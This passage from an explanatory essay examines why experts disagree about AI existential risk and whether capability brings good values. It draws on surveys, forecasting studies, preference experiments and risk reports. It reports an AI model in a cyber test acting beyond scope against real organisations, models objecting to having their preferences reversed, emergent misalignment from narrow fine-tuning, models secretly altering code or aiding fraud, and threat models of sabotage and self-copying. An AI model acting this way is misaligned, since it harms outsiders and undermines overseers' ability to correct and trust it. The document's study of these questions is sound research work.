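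Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among those familiar with the concept, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it.

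A small experiment in the survey provides a more direct test. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. When the respondents rated the statements again, their answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that any of the texts had an effect. The result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the concepts to them, though a few minutes of reading can't replace years of familiarity with a field.

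Field reports no probabilities of catastrophe from the respondents, so the survey can show that people who are calm about AI tend to see it as a controllable tool, but not how much any belief changes anyone's p(doom). Opinions may also have changed since the survey. Field warns that rapid progress can make such results out of date within a few years.

### Looking for cruxes

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute collected probabilities from 11 participants sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it, and asked how new evidence would change their estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and a journal version appeared in 2025.

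The researchers chose participants who disagreed about AI risk. All the sceptics had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community recommended most of the worried participants. Experts outside these two groups may disagree for other reasons.

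The participants argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing response of politicians and the public to AI rather than anything the sceptics had told them. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

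The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, a few of which were near-duplicates. All but one of the questions concerned events that might happen by 2030. For each question, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the risk estimate would have to be if it didn't.

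Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be found copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If finding this would raise their risk estimate to 28%, not finding it must lower the estimate to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. A question scores highly if the event is reasonably likely and the two estimates are far apart. This question would be one of the better cruxes for the worried group, but answering it would give the person only about 2% of the information they would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

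Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant. One of the most useful questions for this was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The pair with the median score was a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. The worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while the sceptic's would hardly move in either case. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the answer should reduce the disagreement by about 5%, equivalent to narrowing a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

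The two groups also cared about different events. Before taking any of these events into account, their median estimates were 25% and 0.1%:

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's estimate if it happens | Sceptics' estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
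| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 17% | 1.3% |

For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be people like themselves changing their minds. The sceptics wouldn't change their estimate at all if alignment researchers became less worried. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, there was little reason to follow them later.

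### Whether any crux concerned AI values

None of the 37 questions is about whether more intelligent AIs would have better values. Two are about instrumental convergence. One is whether researchers will publish at least four demonstrations of it in different fields, and the other is whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts will agree that "most sufficiently intelligent agents" would pursue goals such as self-preservation. Neither answer would change the median participant's estimate in either group.

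Both groups named instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern, so this result doesn't show that it is irrelevant to them. Some participants thought that demonstrations would be easy to produce or that the question was too vague. Rosenberg and colleagues think the wording may explain the result, since related questions about AIs seeking power or avoiding shutdown scored better.

The search for cruxes was also likely to miss the orthogonality thesis, because nobody will settle a claim about all possible minds by 2030. The researchers could have adapted their method by asking each participant for two risk estimates, one assuming that capability brings good values and one assuming that it doesn't, but they did not.

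Some of the answers still provide an indirect test. If AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people on two occasions, it would be hard to keep believing that capable systems reliably become good in time. The sceptics' median estimate would then rise more than tenfold, but only to 1.3%, far below the worried group's original 25%. Most of their optimism must therefore come from something those events wouldn't undermine, such as a belief that killing everyone is very difficult. The test isn't perfect, because someone could blame the deaths on accidents or expect later, more intelligent systems to behave better.

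Participants disagreed more about goals in their written arguments than the list of cruxes shows. A sceptic with the alias Dean saw a "high probability" that superintelligence would be neutral or good for people because of its development and "inherent qualities". This view comes close to rejecting the practical reading of the thesis. Riley, in the worried group, made an argument similar to the counting argument, describing the preservation of human civilisation as a "very narrow and delicate target" that an AI would almost certainly miss unless people directed it there.

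Another sceptic, Claire, considered AI just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent. Taken literally, this gives a *c* of about 0.5 in the earlier formula, which would halve the risk. But Claire's first forecast was the lowest in the group, at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, and removing the halving would only raise it to two in a billion. Nearly all of Claire's optimism must come from a separate argument that extinction would require many steps, several of them very unlikely.

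The same calculation works for the groups. If the sceptics had agreed with the worried group about everything except *c*, they would have needed a *c* of 0.994 to get from 20% to 0.12%. Some sceptics hoped that AI would be benign, but the group's main arguments included how hard it would be to kill everyone, how many things would have to go wrong and how people could respond. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had similar doubts about total disempowerment.

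### Different dates and different outcomes

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differing views on when AI will far exceed human abilities in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. The orthogonality thesis bears most directly on the second question, but so do instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and the study does not separate the three.

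The participants' forecasts for different kinds of extinction by 2100 give some idea of how much the development of dangerous goals matters. The worried group's median for extinction caused intentionally by AI was 12%, against 0.02% for the sceptics, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference. Doubts that anything could kill everyone should lower the forecasts for both kinds of extinction. If they lowered both by the same factor, the groups' views about AI acting on its own would have to account for the remaining factor of about 36.

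This is the study's best evidence that beliefs about AI's goals matter. A *c* of 0.97 could produce a factor of that size, but so could a belief that AI will remain a tool, that people will keep it under control, or that developers will align it. The sceptics mentioned all three possibilities when describing the futures they expected.

The forecasts for the wider set of harms over the next thousand years point more towards timing. These harms could come from misuse or from AI's own actions, and the medians for different periods were:

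| When one of these harms first happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Because these are medians, the columns don't have to add up to 100%. The worried group expects most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expect most of it later. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics expected physical tasks, slow adoption and work that still needs humans to delay the transfer of power.

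The sceptics gave a substantial chance of serious harm in later centuries, when they expected AI to be much more powerful. If they trusted intelligence to make AI good, they should have expected the danger to fall as AI improved. They could have been thinking mainly of misuse, so their forecasts don't prove that they accept the practical reading. But their low estimates for this century seem to come more from expecting slow change than from confidence that AI will have good values. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* similarly reports that Karger, one of the researchers, contrasts the groups' views on how abruptly the world changes, how well people can coordinate and how resilient society is.

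The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. A sceptic might be unable to refute the orthogonality thesis and still give it little weight, because clever arguments about the distant future have often been wrong. Proving the thesis would hardly change that sceptic's estimate. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader questioned whether the worried group trusts long arguments in general or only this one. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has.

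### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger set of arguments without recruiting participants. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that often features scientists and technology executives. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026, and two were unavailable.

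DeepSeek and Claude each summarised the guests' statements and extracted their conclusions, with the chain of premises behind each one. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the results and made the final choice. The premises could be claims about present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models also supplied unstated premises that a guest seemed to assume, and 76% of the conclusions had at least one of these.

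Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 concerned existential risk. The models classified 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as true contradictions.

For each contradictory pair, the models looked for premises that could not both be true. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on another one. For instance, two people might disagree about whether safeguards will work only because they disagree about how suddenly AI will improve. The disagreement about AI improvement would then be the root.

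The average composition of the roots was:

| Type of disagreement | Share of roots | Share of all premises in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Disagreements about causes and forecasts were more common than one would expect from how often guests made such claims, and disagreements about facts were much rarer. The value judgements in the table are the speakers' own, such as whether human extinction would be bad, rather than claims about what an AI would value. A dispute over whether intelligence makes an AI kinder would probably count as a disagreement about causes, or about definitions if someone argued that a system without moral understanding isn't truly intelligent. The 40.1% would therefore include any such dispute, along with many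 others unrelated to the thesis.

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose risk estimates are near opposite extremes. In the models' analysis, their disagreement has three roots: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether past success in countering new technologies is any guide to a danger that allows no second chance. Four other disagreements, such as whether engineers can guarantee obedience, follow from the first root. None of these seven disagreements is about whether an intelligent AI would have good values.

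The comparison uses only one conclusion from each man's interview, so it could miss beliefs they expressed elsewhere or never mentioned. It does show that they can disagree almost completely without either of them referring to the orthogonality thesis.

Another comparison suggests that the method can overlook a dispute about the thesis. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that the case for AI risk is contradictory because the system would have to be capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a software bug or blind obedience to a rule could lead it to do so. The orthogonality thesis is the natural reply, but the models matched his objection with Yudkowsky's claim that an AI could find security flaws and escape onto the internet. They classified the disagreement as causal and described it without mentioning goals.

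### Counting the arguments that deny the thesis

The appendix to Koçak and colleagues' paper groups the arguments about existential risk by causal story and gives the number of chains for each, so readers can count how often guests denied or relied on the thesis. Under five broad questions, the optimistic groups contain 21, 29, 12, 20 and 19 chains, or 101 in total, and the pessimistic groups contain 35, 35, 16, 16 and 13, or 115. These totals exceed the 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, presumably because some conclusions rest on several chains and some chains fit more than one story.

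Only one optimistic story, "Genuine intelligence precludes single-minded catastrophic goals" (four chains from four speakers), plainly denies the thesis. In this story, real intelligence involves weighing many goals, and a system clever enough to destroy the world would also be clever enough to reason about ethics, so catastrophe from a single-minded AI is "incoherent or unlikely". If such a catastrophe is incoherent, even the possibility reading of the thesis is false, but if it is only unlikely, the argument is against the practical reading.

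Three other stories could be included in a more generous count:

| Optimistic story | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine intelligence rules out single-minded catastrophic goals | 4 | 4 |
| Advanced AIs would be curious about people or lose interest in them, and so would spare or protect them | 0 | 3 |
| A superintelligence would be so different from people that their interests would not conflict | 0 | 1 |
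| An AI brilliant enough to cure cancer could not be stupid enough to kill everyone in the process | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 9 |
| Share of the 101 optimistic chains | 4% | 9% |

The three extra stories are borderline because none of them includes the claim that intelligence makes an AI morally good. An AI that loses interest in people is compatible with Bostrom's claim, and the danger would then depend on whether it wanted the resources people need. But all three stories rest on the assumption that a highly intelligent AI is unlikely to have goals fatal to humans, so they conflict with at least the stronger readings of Bostrom's claim. Two further chains contain the objection that predictions of doom are unfalsifiable and contradictory, which sounds like Andreessen's. Adding them would bring the total to 11 chains, or 11%.

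Another nine optimistic chains use a form of the thesis. In six, guests make LeCun's argument that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. In the other three, they argue that intelligence and autonomy are separable, so a very intelligent system can remain under control. On the generous count, guests used the separation of intelligence from motivation as a reason for optimism as often as they denied it, and on the strict count, more than twice as often.

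The most common optimistic argument, which appears in ten chains, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. This argument does not depend on values. In another eight chains, the argument is that the danger comes from people misusing AI. Others cite human oversight or threats that seem more urgent.

The thesis is more prominent on the pessimistic side. The largest pessimistic story has 14 chains from 12 speakers, or 12% of the total. In it, AIs become far more capable than people, pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and seek resources and self-preservation as means to those goals. One step, "the majority of possible goal structures have no place for humans", is the premise of the counting argument.

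The models combined similar chains into one story, so some of the 12 guests may have said only that an AI could have bad goals, without making the counting argument. Six more chains emphasise how different an AI's mind could be from a human's. Including them would raise the pessimistic count to 20 chains, or 17%. The other large stories are about technology advancing faster than people can control it, AI improving itself and safety research falling behind.

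Nobody has fully checked the decisions behind these counts. Two doctoral students examined 200 chains, covering AI risks of all kinds, and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries the models had written, and their check didn't cover the later grouping into stories. The strict count includes only four chains, so a few different decisions by the models could double or halve it. The guests are also not a representative sample of experts. One host chose them, they come from many fields, and some may have said what suited the conversation.

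The count also leaves out assumptions that guests didn't state. A pessimist who warns that AI will escape human control usually assumes that it won't be kind afterward. This assumption is the practical reading of the orthogonality thesis, and the argument depends on it even if the guest never mentions it. The silence is still some evidence that optimists don't often challenge the assumption, because pessimists would have more reason to defend it if they did.

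The number of chains does not show how much each argument matters to the person who makes it. A guest might mention five reasons for optimism while relying almost entirely on one. The podcast study also contains no risk estimates to compare with the arguments.

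## What tests of AI systems and published risk assessments rest on

Podcast guests and survey respondents argue mostly about AI systems that nobody has built, but experiments on existing systems can show whether values change as capability grows and whether a little extra training can give a capable system bad values. Companies and outside evaluators also publish assessments of how dangerous particular systems are, which they can do without taking a position on the orthogonality thesis.

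### Preferences that become more alike

The independence reading holds that an AI's intelligence gives almost no information about its goals. If so, the goals of highly capable AIs should be no more alike than those of weak ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this on 23 language models. They compiled 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because a model that always picks the first option has no real preference.

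There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about the most informative ones and fitted a formula to the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, for how much the model wants it, and a variance, σ², for how much that varies. The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

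Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. If *x*'s average utility is 1 point higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the number is 1 and the model picks *x* about 84% of the time.

More capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, gave more consistent answers. An inconsistent model might prefer a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios formed such a cycle. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

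Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by treating each model's list of utilities as a direction in space and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means that the models have the same preferences in the same proportions, and 0 means that their preferences are unrelated. The similarity rose substantially with capability, even between models of different families. Aaronson and Taylor discuss a different angle, the one between intelligence and values rather than between the values of two AIs.

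The result counts against the independence reading, at least for language models, because a model's high capability helps to predict its preferences. However, models could appear to converge partly because more capable ones answer more consistently. If random variation makes up half of the variance in each of two weak models' measured utilities, the correlation between them will be only about 0.5 even if the models' underlying preferences are identical. If it makes up a tenth, the correlation will be 0.9.

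Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes mainly from overlapping training data. If so, more capable models agree more because they absorb the same material better, and a model trained on different material might not come to agree with them. Companies also train their chatbots in similar ways after the models have learned from human writing, which could have the same effect. On either explanation, the values come from the data and the training, and greater capability only helps a model absorb them, so the practical reading could still be true. A better test would compare equally capable models that had learned from very different material, ideally including some that had learned nothing from human writing.

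### What the models converged on

Mazeika and colleagues also examined which outcomes the models wanted. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models clustered together politically, which fits earlier findings that language models lean left. Other preferences concern AI itself:

| Outcome | Models' preferences |
|---|---|
| AI gains power by force | More capable models dislike this more, with some exceptions |
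| AI gains power without force | Models moderately favour this, whatever their capability |
| AIs similar to the model multiply | Models moderately favour this |
| The model's own preferences later reverse | More capable models object more to large reversals |

The models' growing dislike of force is good for people, but their growing objection to having their preferences reversed is a concern, because developers may need to change an AI's values to correct it. Both findings come from answers to questions about imaginary futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say these answers do not show that current models actively resist correction.

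Some of the preferences were alarming. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life had roughly the same utility as ten American lives, and its own well-being ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers compared lives across countries by fitting a curve, U = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to the utility of *N* lives in each country, then calculating how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another.

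The logarithm can make a small bias look enormous. If two countries' curves have the same *a*, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of only 2.3*a* between their values of *b*, because ln 10 is about 2.3. That gap equals the difference between the values the model assigns to one life and ten lives in the same country. A model that assigns little extra value to saving more people could produce a shocking exchange rate from a slight preference for one country. Whether the model has a strong preference for one country or is nearly indifferent to the number of lives saved, it would have picked up an attitude that most people would reject. Heylighen and the optimists who expect alignment by default may be right that models absorb human values from human writing, but models also absorb bad values from it.

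Mazeika and colleagues used US census data to simulate an assembly of citizens, then changed a model's preferences to match the assembly's. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations they had not used to change it. The experiment modestly supports the possibility reading, since the same kind of model could hold different sets of values.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A more dramatic change comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model broadly misaligned in its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or social views, which have little to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak,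 in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, because the fine-tuned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which come from different companies. They could even produce it with a single "rank-1 adapter", which tightly restricts how training can change a network. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all 16.8 million numbers independently, while a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 adjustable numbers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal signals while it runs, can also cause the effect without retraining.

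This supports the possibility reading for systems about as capable as today's, because their capability did not prevent them from acquiring, or at least expressing, bad values. It also fits the practical reading, because the models' earlier good behaviour came from training and a little more training undid it. It would support the no-extra-difficulty reading only if the altered models were as good as the originals at everything else.

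A model that learned to write insecure code also became malicious in conversation. This is evidence against treating an AI's goals as a random draw, because if they were, there would be no particular reason to expect the two behaviors together. They presumably go together because they do in human writing, where people who sabotage software tend to be untrustworthy in other ways.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would do this from the model's internal signals as it read them before fine-tuning. The changes fine-tuning made to these signals also overlapped considerably between the training examples and the unrelated test questions. In one case, they varied the training schedule to look for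 a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

So what a model becomes depends on its earlier state as well as on the new examples. This is further evidence that a model's goals depend on its training, but it provides little evidence about intelligence. These experiments vary the training, whereas estimating *c* would require comparing the same training at increasing levels of capability.

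They may be more relevant to *m*, the risk if capability alone doesn't bring safe values. Thorstad doubts that known faults in training would make an advanced AI disregard human disempowerment. Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow fault can have much broader effects than its content suggests. But the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately, and a developer who tested the resulting model would have a good chance of noticing the problem. An optimist could also hope that good behaviour spreads in the same way, so that training a model to be honest about some things would make it decent in general.

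### A capable model that exceeded its instructions

Researchers produced emergent misalignment on purpose, but a highly capable model recently misbehaved in a test after its developer had tried to align it. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

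A model this capable presumably understood that hacking outsiders is normally wrong, so the incident is some evidence against the idea that capability alone brings safe conduct. It is weak evidence about the model's final goals, because the institute had asked it to hack something and it may have misjudged where the exercise ended. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic had itself played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, calling them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that are summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

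Simulations can separate these explanations better, because researchers control the whole situation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later events, and coached whistleblowers. The whistleblower coaching might come from ordinary moral ideas that the model learned from human writing. A model can disobey its developers because its values are bad, or because it acts on values that many people share. Partial value convergence could therefore make an AI kinder without making it more obedient.

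### Assessing particular systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. Among other dangers, it considers whether a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation could sabotage safety research, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The rating covers only a few existing models, whereas a p(doom) also covers whatever companies might build later, so someone with a p(doom) of 50% could agree with it.

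The argument has eight main claims and resembles Carlsmith's steps, though Anthropic states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely" instead of multiplying probabilities. Anthropic accepts that its models sometimes misbehave but argues that the expected harm from the known problems is low. It thinks severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic thinks people would probably prevent a catastrophe.

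Anthropic gives four reasons for doubting that its models have hidden, pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. Neither these reasons nor the eight claims include the idea that intelligence improves a model's values. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) relied on similar evidence, including training incentives and the difficulty of producing a coherently misaligned model. Anthropic expects good behaviour because of how it trains its models, which is compatible with the practical reading.

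To appeal to earlier models, Anthropic has to assume that values stay roughly the same from one model to a somewhat more capable one, though not that they improve. If similar training could produce any possible goals, Anthropic could infer little about the next model from the good behaviour of the last. It lists as one limitation of its argument that a model's tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

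Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a testing organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

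Their reason makes the thesis unnecessary. Suppose the risk from a system is the chance that it has dangerous goals, multiplied by the chance that it would succeed in causing a catastrophe if it had them. With some purely illustrative numbers, the risk would be:

| | 1% chance of dangerous goals | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of success | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 50% chance of success | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |

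A system with at most a 0.1% chance of succeeding if it tried to cause a catastrophe poses at most a 0.1% risk of deliberately causing one, even if its goals are certainly terrible. An evaluator of such a system doesn't need to know how intelligence affects values. Even for a more capable system, test results and knowledge of how its developers trained it are much better evidence about its goals than the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about all possible minds.

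The same applies to broader reviews of the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel that included representatives of 29 countries. In a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report warns that people are more likely to lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. That is true whether such goals are common or rare among possible minds, and it doesn't assume anything about whether more capable systems will have better goals. The report also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

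### Assessing much more capable systems

Evaluators can rely on limited capability only while systems remain limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the danger from AI that automates AI research, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR also thinks the models may plausibly have crossed their early-warning threshold already. As systems become more capable, evaluators have to move from the top row of the table towards the bottom row, where the chance of dangerous goals makes a large difference.

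Good behaviour in current systems may not show how large that chance is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection slightly more than what a typical human would want, but he is still very worried about future systems.

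RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, gives probabilities for a similar view. He thinks there is about a 90% chance that today's AIs try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, and about an 80% chance that, if so, early superintelligences will too. Together, these imply about a 72% chance that both are true. He still believes that even if people only ever build such AIs, the existential risk from misalignment exceeds 10%, because of what the AIs might do on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the discussion, doubts this last claim and thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals.

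Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, asked whether the claim about today's AIs would also be true of human slaves. A slave may do what the owner intends almost all the time without sharing the owner's goals, and may stop obeying once escape is possible. Observing that a system obeys therefore can't show how it would behave with much more power.

An assessment of a much more capable system would have to extrapolate from weaker ones, so it would need a view on how values change with capability. Assuming that values improve by themselves means rejecting the practical reading, which would need strong evidence. An assessor who assumes that values stay the same can accept that reading, but still has to explain why training will keep working. The trends that Mazeika and colleagues measured don't clearly favour either assumption, because the more capable models were more opposed both to taking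 power by force and to having their own values changed.
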